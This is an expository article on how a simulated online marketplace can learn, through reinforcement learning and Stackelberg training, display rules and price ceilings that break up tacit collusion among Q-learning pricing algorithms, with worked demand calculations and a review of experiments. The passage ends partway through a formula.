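# Training a Marketplace's Display Rule to Prevent Collusion Among Pricing Algorithms

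## Collusion by pricing algorithms, and display rules designed by hand

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues at Harvard (2022) trained a simulated online marketplace to decide which sellers its buyers would see. The sellers set their prices by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by profit. Without intervention, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. The marketplace also used reinforcement learning, and it found display rules that lowered those prices.

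Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is hard to prosecute. A marketplace can respond in another way because it controls the buy box, the part of the page where it chooses which sellers' offers a buyer sees. It can make a seller's exposure there depend on the seller's price. The Harvard group took its market model from earlier experiments on learning sellers and used two display rules that economists had designed by hand for comparison.

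### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products on one platform over repeated rounds. In each round, both sellers post a price and the platform picks which of them to display. Buyers then choose among the displayed products or buy nothing, so a hidden seller makes no sales that round.

Demand follows the logit model, a standard tool in economics. A buyer values each product at its quality *a* minus its price *p*, plus a random term for personal taste, and takes whichever option comes out highest. The scale parameter μ sets how widely tastes vary. When μ is close to zero the products are near-perfect substitutes and almost everyone buys the cheaper one. With the number of buyers set to one and the quality of buying nothing set to zero, the model comes down to four lines:

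- L = e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1
- Seller 1's share of buyers: D₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / L
- Seller 1's profit: (p₁ − c) × D₁, where c is the cost of one unit
- Consumer surplus: μ × ln L

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from the products on display, net of prices. If the platform hides a seller, that seller's term drops out of L and surplus falls, even if the other seller's price doesn't change. Choice therefore has value in itself in this model, and every display rule discussed below has to account for that.

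The usual settings are quality 2, cost 1 and μ = 0.25. The competitive (Bertrand–Nash) price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives p − c = μ/(1 − D). Two sellers acting as one monopolist would instead set p − c = μ/(1 − 2D), because they lose nothing when a buyer switches from one product to the other. Calculated from these formulas, the competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.22 per round and consumer surplus is about 0.72. The joint-monopoly price is about 1.92, at which each seller earns 0.34 and consumer surplus is about 0.33. Full collusion therefore raises profits by about half and cuts consumer surplus by more than half.

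### How the sellers learn

The sellers use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates it from experience. Here the situation *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round and the action is the seller's next price. After every round the seller revises a single cell of its table:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

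The learning rate α, often 0.15, is the weight on the latest experience. The discount factor δ, usually 0.95, is the weight on the future. Since a seller can only learn about prices it has tried, it experiments. Its exploration rate is the probability that it picks a random price instead of the one it currently rates best. This rate starts at one and decays as e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds. With β = 0.00001, a seller still picks at random 37% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and less than 1% of the time after 500,000.

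The table records what both sellers charged last time, so the algorithm can learn a reaction such as "price low after the other seller has undercut", even though this procedure includes nothing about collusion or even the rival's profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether it does. They gave each seller 15 possible prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, which makes a table of 3,375 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each choice of learning settings, and stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the full monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β. In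 their main case it was 85%, which by the formulas above means profits about 44% above the competitive level. Learning took about 400,000 rounds when the sellers explored little and several million when they explored a great deal.

High prices alone do not establish collusion, since sellers that had failed to learn might also charge too much. So the economists removed the conditions that collusion needs. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, so that the sellers gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also ended up close to the competitive outcome.

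In their most telling test, they waited until learning had finished and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then carried on as they had learned to. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at their old prices within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut, and the seller that had cut first lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers priced below it in the following round, which suggests punishment rather than a passive drift back to the old prices.

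Collusion weakened but did not disappear in harder settings. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and it fell below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random.

### Would real firms end up here?

Economists disagree about how much this matters outside the simulation. *Artificial Collusion* (2022), a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, examined the algorithm's inner workings and found "no immediate reason for alarm". The later version, published in *Management Science*, gives two main reasons. Q-learning takes so long to reach collusive equilibria that they are irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. It also requires competitors to commit to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and to start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Coordinating all this would seem to require an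 explicit cartel agreement, which is already illegal.

At a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar of profit 100 rounds away is worth less than a cent today, and these sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Software reprices every few minutes, so a realistic discount factor per round is far closer to one. But this only partly addresses the problem, because Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain starts to fall again when the discount factor gets very near one, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

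Their paper had addressed the problem of speed before the critique appeared, and it offers better replies than this one. One is that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. Another is that firms could train their software in simulation before deploying it. To see how much of that training would carry over, the economists paired sellers that had learned to collude with new partners. The profit gain dropped at once from 85% to about 20%, so the sellers had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. The gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. More efficient algorithms might be quicker still, though Calvano and colleagues left that for others to test. The result also doesn't depend on sellers moving simultaneously. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* reports collusive equilibria between Q-learners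 that set prices in turn, provided the list of allowed prices is short. With a longer list, the sellers increasingly fell into price cycles, still above the competitive level.

The point about commitment is harder to answer. The re-paired sellers were all Q-learners of one design, and Calvano and colleagues listed competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open question. They showed that a seller is nearly impossible to exploit once it has finished learning, since in the main case its price was within 0.2% of the best it could do against its rival. They did not settle whether a cleverer rival could exploit it while it is still learning, and a firm choosing its software has to go through that period first.

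The experiments are good evidence that punishing strategies can arise from trial and error alone, but much weaker evidence that independent firms would choose software that behaves this way. Most research on display rules assumes that sellers use Q-learning, so it has the same weakness.

### Showing only the cheapest

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, asked what a marketplace could do about sellers whose pricing algorithms collude. Under the simpler of their two rules, price-directed prominence (PDP), the platform shows only the cheapest seller or sellers, so a seller gains a lot by undercutting its rivals.

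Whether buyers gain depends on how the sellers behave. With two sellers and the settings above, theory gives the following prices and surpluses (again worked out here):

| | Both sellers shown | Only the cheaper one shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | price 1.47, surplus 0.72 | price 1.00, surplus 1.00 |
| Sellers act as a cartel | price 1.92, surplus 0.33 | price 1.80, surplus 0.29 |

Competing sellers undercut each other for the single slot until the price falls to cost, and buyers are better off despite having less choice. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of competing sellers as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of them.

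Cartel members don't compete to be displayed. They post the same price, and the platform chooses between them at random. The cartel price still falls slightly, because a monopolist with only one product on display can't keep the buyers who would have switched to its second product when it raised the price of the first. The reduction is too small to make up for the lost choice, so buyers end up worse off. PDP can break up a cartel only if its members are impatient. Two sellers can sustain full collusion under the rule whenever their discount factor is above one half, and the simulated sellers' discount factor is 0.95.

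In the simulations, Q-learning sellers partly colluded, charging 1.68 on average with no rule in place. That is lower than in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, probably in part because sellers here could price as low as cost, a change that had also reduced collusion in the earlier work. When every buyer saw only one seller, prices fell by 7%, but consumer surplus also fell by about 7%. By contrast, with μ = 0.05, where buyers see the products as nearly identical and lose little when one is hidden, PDP lowered prices by 8% and raised surplus by 35%.

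These figures depend on how the sellers learn. Johnson and colleagues reran the comparison for 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 70% of buyers seeing one seller and the rest seeing both. PDP helped buyers in 83% of the combinations when the products were near-identical, but in only 13% at the usual μ of 0.25. With three sellers at that μ, it never helped.

### Making a price cut hard to punish

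Collusion lasts because a seller that cuts its price expects its rivals to retaliate. The second rule, Dynamic PDP, keeps favouring a seller in the rounds after it cuts its price. The cheapest seller in the first round gets the display slot to itself and keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount.

With one slot and a cushion of 0.30, the value that Johnson and colleagues used in most of their simulations, the two sellers above would earn the most as a cartel by charging 1.80 and sharing the sales. By the formulas above, each would earn an average of 0.276 per round. If one seller cuts its price slightly, it wins the slot, and from the next round on it can charge 1.30. Its rival could then take the slot only by pricing below 1.00 and selling at a loss. The defector therefore earns 0.283 in every later round, more than its share of the cartel's profit.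 Both sellers have this option, but they cannot both earn more than half of the monopoly profit, so the cartel collapses. The same argument rules out any other price above cost, however patient the sellers are.

The learning sellers lowered their prices under Dynamic PDP, but the prices stayed well above cost. At μ = 0.25, the most effective version of the rule cut prices by about 18% and raised consumer surplus by 25%, whereas plain PDP had lowered it. When products were nearly identical, the gain in consumer surplus reached 75%. With three sellers, the best gain was only 13%, but Dynamic PDP helped buyers more reliably, doing so in 98% of the learning settings tried.

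The rule achieved less than theory predicted, partly because the sellers' tables recorded past prices but not which seller held the slot, although the best price depends on it. When the economists added that information, the gain at μ = 0.25 doubled to 50%. Without it, the rule worked best when a few buyers still saw both products. The benefit dropped sharply once every buyer saw only one seller, probably because a seller with no sales earns zero over a wide range of prices and can't tell whether to raise or lower its price.

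All these percentages come from the 2020 working paper. The abstract of the version published in *Econometrica*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), gives no figures but keeps the conclusion that gains for buyers may require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

### What the platform earns

A marketplace has little reason to adopt a display rule that costs it money, and whether a rule does so depends on how the marketplace charges sellers. If it takes a fixed fee per unit sold, it earns more when total sales rise. In the logit model, total sales rise exactly when consumer surplus does, as long as all buyers see the same products, so the marketplace's interests largely match the buyers'.

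Lower prices can reduce the income of a platform that takes a percentage of revenue. In the simulations of Johnson and colleagues, revenue per visitor always fell, so the platform could recover the loss only if better deals attracted more visitors. With 70% of buyers seeing one seller, a platform using Dynamic PDP at μ = 0.25 would need 2% more visitors for every 1% of extra consumer surplus, but only 0.3% more if the products were nearly identical.

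The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) shows that a platform charging a percentage fee can benefit from lower prices when sellers' costs are high enough that prices without a rule exceed the revenue-maximizing level. In that case, dynamic PDP raises the platform's payoff even against two fully colluding sellers. When costs are close to zero, a platform that cares only about its commission loses from either rule. Plain PDP always lowers the platform's payoff against fully colluding sellers because it reduces both prices and sales.

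Dynamic PDP limits buyers to one displayed seller, a drawback that no fee structure removes. Even if that seller priced exactly at cost, surplus in the two-seller market would be 1.00, compared with 1.18 if both sellers were displayed at that price. The supplement extends the rule to several display slots, but at the quality and μ used here, guaranteeing prices at cost with two slots would require nearly 6,000 sellers. Brero and colleagues try to restore the lost choice with threshold rules, which display every seller priced at or below a ceiling.

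## The platform as leader: theory and training method

To choose a good ceiling, a marketplace has to anticipate how sellers will reprice in response. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and followers respond to it. Here the platform is the leader, and its strategy is a display rule π, which maps every pair of posted prices to the set of sellers on display.

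Going first is valuable because the others must take the leader's choice as given. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, illustrate this with the game Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. When they eat together, the person whose favourite it is gets 2 and the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they eat apart. If they choose simultaneously, meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. If one of them commits to their favourite first, the other does better by joining than by eating alone, so the first gets 2.

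### Followers that learn

Textbook models assume that followers play a best response or reach an equilibrium. This assumption is hard to apply here because a display rule leaves the sellers playing a repeated game among themselves, which may have many equilibria, some of them collusive. The platform would have to know which equilibrium the sellers will reach.

Brero and colleagues avoid the question by taking the followers' response to be whatever Q-learning produces. They call the result a "behavioral" Stackelberg problem, since Q-learners need not reach an equilibrium at all. If t* is a round late enough for the sellers to have adapted, the platform looks for the rule that maximises

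CS(π) = E[ sum of U(p_t, π(p_t)) from round t* to round T* ]

where p_t is the pair of prices in round t, U is consumer surplus, and the average E runs over the randomness in the sellers' learning. The last round T* can be finite. Once the sellers stop learning and experimenting, each price pair leads to exactly one next pair, so prices end up repeating in a cycle, and it's enough to measure surplus over that.

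Under this definition, the best rule depends on how the sellers' algorithms learn. A rule that is optimal against these Q-learners could be mediocre against algorithms that learn differently, even if costs and demand stayed the same.

### One training episode

There is no formula for where two Q-learners will end up, so the platform has to try rules and observe the results. The group's method, the Stackelberg POMDP, turns this into a learning problem with a single agent. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Here the agent is the platform, and the sellers, including their learning, are part of its surroundings.

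In each round, the components are:

- **Hidden state:** both sellers' Q-tables, the prices they have just posted and a counter of the rounds so far.
- **Observation:** the posted prices only.
- **Action:** which sellers to display.

An episode begins with the response phase, in which the sellers learn while the market runs for tens of thousands of rounds under the platform's rule. The platform receives no reward during this phase. In the reward phase that follows, the sellers stop updating their tables and keep pricing by what they have learned. The platform's reward in each round is now that round's consumer surplus.

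According to Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper, the rule with the highest expected reward in this learning problem also maximises CS(π). This holds by construction, because the platform's reward is zero in each round of the response phase and U(p_t, π(p_t)) in each round of the reward phase. If the reward phase covers as many rounds as CS(π), the total reward and CS(π) sum the same terms.

The proposition applies to the sellers' behaviour at the end of the response phase, whatever state their learning has reached. In the 2022 experiments, the response phase lasted 50,000 rounds and the reward phase 30. The reward phase was longer than it usually needed to be, since trained sellers usually settled on one price pair or cycled through two or three. The length of the response phase was a compromise, because a longer one would have let the sellers learn more but the platform would have completed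 fewer episodes. Training ran for 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes.

After 50,000 rounds, the sellers' exploration rate was still about 0.6. Brero and colleagues therefore set it to zero for the reward phase, so that the platform's reward would not depend on random prices. They describe this as a way to save computation, and argue that longer phases would have the same effect. That is plausible, because their sellers chose among only five prices. Each Q-table had 125 cells, and a seller could update each cell 400 times on average. But the platform was still training against sellers that had not finished learning, and Proposition 1 doesn't establish whether they would have priced the same way later.

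The sellers also restart their exploration at the beginning of every episode, even though the previous rule probably differed only slightly from the new one. In Battle of the Sexes, Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead let the follower carry over what it had learned. The follower could then get stuck on its own favourite restaurant, and the leader learned to choose that restaurant too.

### Ceilings on price

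In principle, the platform could display any set of sellers at any pair of prices. Brero and colleagues restrict it to threshold rules, in which it chooses only a ceiling τ(p) for each price pair *p*. The ceiling may be constant or vary with the posted prices. If it always equals the lower of the two prices, for example, the rule is PDP, improved so that both sellers appear when they tie.

Proposition 2 justifies the restriction to threshold rules. For any ε above zero, some threshold rule brings consumer surplus to within ε per round of the best achievable, in an equilibrium of the sellers' repeated game. The proof uses a constant price ceiling just above cost.

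Suppose the ceiling is 1.05 and cost is 1. A seller that charges more than 1.05 is not displayed and earns nothing, and one that charges 1.00 or less earns nothing or loses money. Between those prices, a seller always gains by charging more, because its profit peaks only when its margin reaches μ/(1 − D), as it does at the competitive price. That margin is always more than μ, which is 0.25, and the ceiling limits the seller's margin to 0.05. Each seller therefore earns the most by charging exactly 1.05, whatever its rival charges.

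A cartel would also choose 1.05, because the ceiling prevents it from charging more. Lowering the ceiling has made the competitive and collusive outcomes the same, so the sellers have nothing to gain by colluding. By the demand formulas, each seller earns about 0.025 per round, and consumer surplus is 1.13, close to the maximum of 1.18.

In their June 2022 preprint, Brero and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is the only one when the market runs for a fixed number of rounds. In the published version, they consider a market that runs forever and claim only that the outcome is an equilibrium. They don't prove in either version that Q-learners will reach it, though the best response is so simple that the learners have little to coordinate on.

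The rule's weakness is that the platform must know the sellers' cost. If cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10, no price is both profitable and low enough to be displayed. The sellers price above the ceiling and the platform hides both, so buyers can buy nothing and consumer surplus falls to zero, which is worse than under a cartel.

A ceiling that responds to prices might avoid this, because sellers with higher costs tend to post higher prices. But colluding sellers also post higher prices, so a platform that relaxes its ceiling whenever both prices are high gives sellers a reason to raise them together. Brero and colleagues wanted the platform to learn a rule strict enough to discourage collusion but loose enough to keep the market open when costs change.

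### Training the platform

The platform in the 2022 experiments learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that uses two neural networks. The actor is the display rule. It takes in the posted prices and outputs a probability for each possible ceiling. The critic estimates the reward remaining in the episode. The algorithm makes the actor's choices in an episode more likely if the episode turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse.

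Brero and colleagues adapted this standard method in three ways. First, they updated the networks only after the reward phase. The actor's choices receive no reward before that phase, so earlier updates could not have reflected whether the sellers ended up pricing low. Waiting also keeps the actor's settings fixed while the sellers adapt to them.

Second, they gave the critic the sellers' Q-tables and exploration rates during training. The same pair of prices can come up early in an episode, when the sellers are choosing at random, or late, when they have settled, and the expected reward may differ a lot. A critic given only prices can't distinguish the two cases. The actor never receives the private information, so the finished rule can run without it. A real marketplace has no access to its sellers' Q-tables, even for training. The group also tested a critic restricted to what a marketplace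 could observe.

The third change was to have the platform store its first answer to each price pair and reuse it until the episode ends. The actor has to choose partly at random in training to discover better ceilings. But if it drew a new ceiling every time the same prices came up, sellers could see the same price rewarded in one round and punished in the next. Brero and colleagues found that without this memory, the platform improved only slightly in training and never beat the hand-designed rules.

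*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) proves that drawing each answer when it is first needed and storing it is equivalent to drawing a complete fixed rule before the episode and revealing it piece by piece. The sellers therefore face one consistent rule throughout an episode, and the platform still explores because it draws a new rule for the next one. The platform also makes far fewer decisions. With 15 possible prices and identical treatment of the two sellers, it has only 120 price pairs to answer, however many rounds the sellers take to learn. However, the platform can't learn a rule that deliberately randomises, which in some games is the best commitment.

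### The same rule in both phases

The 2026 paper also extends the theory beyond Q-learning sellers to any followers who learn about the leader's strategy only through queries, in which they present the leader with a situation and observe what it does. Sellers query the platform whenever they post prices and see who is displayed. The theory would not cover software that read the platform's source code to work out the best price. It allows followers to have private information, such as their costs, and does not require their learning to reach an equilibrium.

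Every strategy the leader could commit to corresponds to exactly one "memoryless" policy in the Stackelberg POMDP, with the same expected reward (Theorem 5.1). A memoryless policy depends only on the leader's current situation, which may include the history of the current game, and not on earlier queries. Because the rewards match, the best memoryless policy is also the best commitment against those followers. In the proof, the leader answers queries during the response phase exactly as it would in real play, so the followers arrive at the same strategies as they would under the actual commitment. The reward phase is then a fresh game against those strategies, and it is the only phase that earns a reward.

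The leader must have no memory, although in most POMDPs memory helps an agent by giving it information about the hidden state. A leader with memory could work out which phase it was in and switch strategies when rewards began, earning them with a strategy the followers had not adapted to. Gerstgrasser and Parkes had already pointed out that earlier work relied on this condition without stating it.

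Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the danger in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 in a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. The follower first queried the leader for its action in the opening round, in a round after the follower cooperated, and in a round after the follower defected. The follower then played a strategy trained to do well against a leader with those responses. Some leaders also received a signal indicating whether they were being queried or playing the actual game.

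All the leaders with the signal scored 0 per round, the highest payoff in the game, and all those without it scored −0.8. The leaders with the signal gave answers that persuaded the follower to cooperate, and then defected in every round. A follower that had known this would have defected too, leaving the leader with −2 per round. A leader that plays as its answers say can earn −0.8 by defecting in the first round and then copying the follower's previous move, which makes steady cooperation the follower's best reply. The leader then gets 0 once and −1 four times. A check of all eight possible sets of answers shows that none scores higher if the leader actually follows it.

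A marketplace could cheat in a similar way. It could show only the cheaper seller until competition had driven prices down to cost, and then show both, which in theory would raise consumer surplus from 1.00 to 1.18. But sellers that kept learning would find that they no longer had to be cheapest to be displayed, and prices would rise again. If the training method allowed this switch, the measured surplus would be higher than any lasting rule could deliver. The round counter therefore belongs in the hidden state and must not be an input to the actor.

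### Rewards during adaptation

The platform receives zero reward in the response phase, although it could measure consumer surplus in those rounds too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a version of Battle of the Sexes to examine what happens if the leader collects rewards throughout. The leader gets 2 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B. The follower gets 2 at B but only 0.001 at A, so it is slow to discover that joining the leader at A is worthwhile. The follower had ten practice games to learn by Q-learning before one final game.

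When only the final game counted, all 25 trained leaders reached the best outcome, a payoff of 2. When the practice games counted as well, only 5 of 25 did, and the rest got 1. In a second version, in which the leader lost 5 whenever the choices didn't match, none of the 25 reached the best outcome. Committing to A eventually gives the leader a higher payoff than B, but a lower one while the follower slowly adjusts.

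The distortion could be severe with the phase lengths used in the 2022 experiments. If every round counted toward the platform's score, more than 99.9% of them would come from the response phase, when the sellers pick most of their prices at random. Since buyers value choice, a platform scored mainly on random prices would have a strong incentive to display every seller, which amounts to not intervening.

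Ignoring the adjustment period is still a value judgment. The 2026 paper accepts that a leader may reasonably care about this period, for instance when the followers are people. Buyers on a real marketplace would pay the prices sellers charged while learning, so a rule that works only after hundreds of thousands of rounds could cost them a lot of money before it took effect.

### Credit for the response phase

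The platform receives no reward in the response phase, but its decisions there determine how the sellers will price, so the learning algorithm has to give those decisions credit for the later reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show what goes wrong when it doesn't, using an example small enough to solve by hand.

Suppose a leader chooses 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The follower queries the leader once and copies the answer, X. The leader then makes a fresh choice, A, with the same probability, and receives a reward of 2X − A. Both X and A equal *p* on average, so the expected reward is 2*p* − *p* = *p*. The true gradient, the change in expected reward per unit of *p*, is therefore +1, and the leader should raise *p* to 1.

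A basic policy-gradient algorithm estimates this gradient from samples. It multiplies the reward by a score for each random choice, which is (choice − p) / (p(1 − p)), and averages the results. The two choices contribute separately:

- From the real choice A: E[(2X − A)(A − p)] / (p(1 − p)) = −1
- From the query answer X: E[(2X − A)(X − p)] / (p(1 − p)) = +2

Together they give the correct +1. An algorithm that leaves out the query gets −1 and moves in the wrong direction, because in the real game choosing 1 only lowers the leader's payoff, and the benefit comes entirely through the follower. In 25 training runs of each version, starting from p = 0.5, the full algorithm reached an average of 0.989 and the one without the query fell to 0.011.

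Display rules have the same structure. Hiding an expensive seller reduces buyers' choice in that round, and its only benefit is that sellers learn to charge less. If the algorithm credited only decisions made in the reward phase, its updates would reflect the reduced choice but not the lower prices. However, the example uses the simplest policy-gradient method, with fresh random choices in both phases, and the 2026 paper does not claim that every training method must keep the queries.

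Gerstgrasser and Parkes had earlier proved a related result for followers that respond perfectly and at once, so that the leader sees no adaptation. In a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader's best strategy is to cooperate first and then copy the follower's last move. The follower then always cooperates, so the leader never has to retaliate and never learns that the threat of retaliation is what keeps the follower cooperating. The follower defects only when the leader is playing a worse strategy, and in those rounds the leader receives −3 for retaliating and −2 for cooperating. Both Q-learning and policy-gradient methods therefore learn to cooperate after a defection, which leads the follower to defect. Evolutionary search, which scores whole strategies rather than single decisions, still succeeded in their experiments.

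A good price ceiling is a threat of this kind. Once sellers have learned to stay below it, the platform almost never needs to hide anyone. During the response phase, however, sellers try high prices thousands of times, and the platform learns from its decisions to hide those sellers.

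## The 2022 experiments and the source of the gain

Brero and colleagues ran their experiments on the two-seller market described above, with quality 2, cost 1 and μ = 0.25. Earlier studies had let sellers choose among fifteen prices. Training a platform as well as the sellers takes far more computing, so the group allowed only five: 0.95, 1.2375, 1.525, 1.8125 and 2.10. The lowest is below cost, so sellers can make money at only four of them. Even so, training one platform took 18 hours on a single processor core. The results published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, are averages over 50 training runs, up from ten in the preprint.

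### Seven conditions

Four of the seven conditions use a learned ceiling, which is either fixed or depends on the posted prices. The platform learns the ceiling either in the Stackelberg POMDP or by ordinary training, in which the platform learns alongside the sellers and receives consumer surplus as its reward every round. The sellers restart their learning after the same number of rounds in both.

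| Condition | Sellers on display | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Both | Below PDP |
| PDP | The cheaper one, with ties broken at random | Above no intervention |
| Dynamic PDP | One, favoured after a price cut | Above PDP |
| Fixed ceiling, ordinary training | All at or below the ceiling | No better than Dynamic PDP |
| Price-dependent ceiling, ordinary training | All at or below the ceiling | No better than Dynamic PDP |
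| Price-dependent ceiling, Stackelberg training | All at or below the ceiling | Close to the maximum of 0.94 |
| Fixed ceiling, Stackelberg training | All at or below the ceiling | The maximum, 0.94 |

Under both Stackelberg-trained rules, the platform ends up showing both sellers, who each charge the lowest price that covers their cost. The platform reaches this outcome more easily with the fixed ceiling, because it has one number to learn instead of one for each pair of prices.

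Brero and colleagues say that the ranking of the hand-designed rules confirms the work of Johnson and colleagues, but the results for plain PDP don't fully match. Johnson and colleagues found that showing every buyer only the cheaper seller lowered consumer surplus by about 7% at this μ, whereas in the 2022 experiments it raised surplus. The short price list is a likely reason. The smallest possible price cut is 0.2875, which is worth more to buyers than the choice they lose.

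### Where the gain comes from

The demand formulas show what the 0.94 consists of. The figures below are worked out here and do not come from the paper.

| Price charged by both sellers | Surplus, both shown | Surplus, one shown | Profit per seller, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2375 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 1.525 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 1.8125 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2.10 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

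The maximum therefore occurs when both sellers are on display at a price of 1.2375. A price of 0.95 would give buyers more, but the sellers would lose money on every sale.

That price is well below the competitive price of about 1.47. If the platform showed both sellers and they stopped colluding, they would settle at 1.525, the nearest price on the list, and surplus would be 0.67. A full cartel would charge 1.8125, for a surplus of 0.41. Buyers gain 0.53 when the learned rule replaces a full cartel. Slightly less than half of that gain comes from undoing the collusion, and the rest comes from pushing prices below the level that ordinary competition would reach.

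The second part of the gain is mostly a transfer from sellers to buyers. Lowering the price from 1.525 to 1.2375 gives buyers about 0.28 more per round and takes about 0.26 from the two sellers combined, so the total rises by only 0.02. Ending a full cartel raises the total by about 0.08. A platform scored only on consumer surplus has no reason to distinguish between these two kinds of gain, and sellers in this model never leave the market, however thin their margins.

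Variety accounts for part of the lead over PDP and Dynamic PDP. Both rules show only one seller, and the highest surplus one seller can give on this price list without selling at a loss is 0.77, at a price of 1.2375. Even if Dynamic PDP had worked perfectly, it would have finished 0.17 behind because buyers had less choice. Any lead beyond 0.17 must come from lower prices. Brero and colleagues plot the surplus under the hand-designed rules but don't give the numbers, so the exact split between variety and price is unclear.

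The fixed ceiling is a price cap enforced through the buy box. At 1.2375, it leaves the sellers only one profitable price, so there is no higher price that punishment could sustain. The ceiling therefore doesn't have to make punishment ineffective, as Dynamic PDP does, and it would lower prices just as much if the sellers had never learned to collude.

The price list probably limited the hand-designed rules too. PDP relies on sellers having an incentive to undercut each other, and with only five prices that incentive can disappear. Two sellers that share the slot at 1.525 earn 0.228 each on average. A seller that undercuts to 1.2375 gets the slot to itself but earns 0.227, so it is slightly worse off even before its rival reacts. With a finer price list, it could undercut by a small amount and almost double its profit.

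Dynamic PDP may have had a similar problem. If the group used a cushion of 0.30, as Johnson and colleagues did in most of their simulations, a seller could safely hold the slot at 1.525. The next price down is only 0.2875 lower, which isn't enough to take the slot, so a rival would have to charge 0.95 and lose money. Surplus could then stay at 0.51. A finer list of prices might not close the gap, because it would also let a fixed ceiling sit closer to cost, but the size of the gap in these experiments depends heavily on where the five prices fall.

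### Why ordinary training fell short

The ordinary training runs had the same ceilings available, including the best one, but still failed to beat Dynamic PDP. This is probably due to the distortion described earlier, in which rewards are higher for showing every seller while the sellers are still adapting. If both sellers pick uniformly at random from the five prices, the same formulas give an average surplus of 0.79 per round for showing everyone. A ceiling of 1.2375 gives 0.62, because the platform often has to hide one or both sellers. Once the sellers have adapted, the ceiling gives 0.94 and showing everyone gives at most 0.67.

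The ordinary versions drop the whole episode structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward schedule. In a separate test in the preprint, Brero and colleagues removed only the platform's memory of its earlier answers within an episode, and learning almost stopped for both fixed and price-dependent ceilings. Stackelberg training therefore depends on keeping the rule unchanged within an episode as well as on delaying the reward.

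### Less information and other markets

Brero and colleagues also trained the platform with a critic that had no access to the sellers' Q-tables or exploration rates, a setting they call learning "in the wild". Both kinds of ceiling still reached or approached the maximum. In the ten-run preprint, results for the fixed ceiling varied less when the critic lacked this information, which suggests that the information had made the critic's task harder.

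The group conjectures that a threshold rule makes the private information redundant because the ceiling alone is enough to predict the episode's reward. The calculation above supports this for a fixed ceiling, which leaves sellers one sensible price whatever their tables contain. The conjecture is less obviously true for a ceiling that moves with prices, though the experiment worked there too.

The phrase "in the wild" overstates the result. The platform still needed 50 million rounds and sellers that relearned their prices about 1,000 times. At one round every five minutes, that would take around 475 years. A real marketplace would have to train in simulation, where it could read its simulated sellers' Q-tables anyway. The test is useful because it shows that the method still works when the critic has less information.

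Brero and colleagues also varied how similar the products are. The highest possible surplus is 0.8 at μ = 0.05, where buyers see the products as nearly identical, and 1.08 at μ = 0.40, where they see them as more distinct. The learned rules came close to the maximum and beat every baseline in both markets. Comparing the two markets helps separate the effect of price on surplus from the effect of variety. When both sellers charge 1.2375, showing the second one adds about 0.03 to surplus at μ = 0.05 and about 0.25 at μ = 0.40. Lost choice can therefore explain very little of any shortfall in the hand-designed rules' results when products are nearly identical, but much of it when they are distinct.

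In the main experiments, all sellers restart their exploration exactly when the platform changes its rule, which real sellers would not do. The group therefore ran a version in which each seller restarted at random moments, once per episode on average. The platform still learned near-optimal rules, and the fixed ceiling reached the maximum after 15 million rounds, much sooner than in the main runs. Part of that speed comes from the scoring, which used a separate test episode every 100,000 rounds. In these test episodes, the platform always used its preferred ceiling, without random experimentation, and the sellers did not restart partway through. The result shows that the platform can learn from a noisier market, but leaves open how well its price-dependent rules hold prices down while sellers keep restarting.

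A marketplace may not know how highly buyers value each product, so it may be unable to compute consumer surplus. Brero and colleagues replaced the reward with

μ × ln(sum of e^(−p/μ) over the sellers on display)

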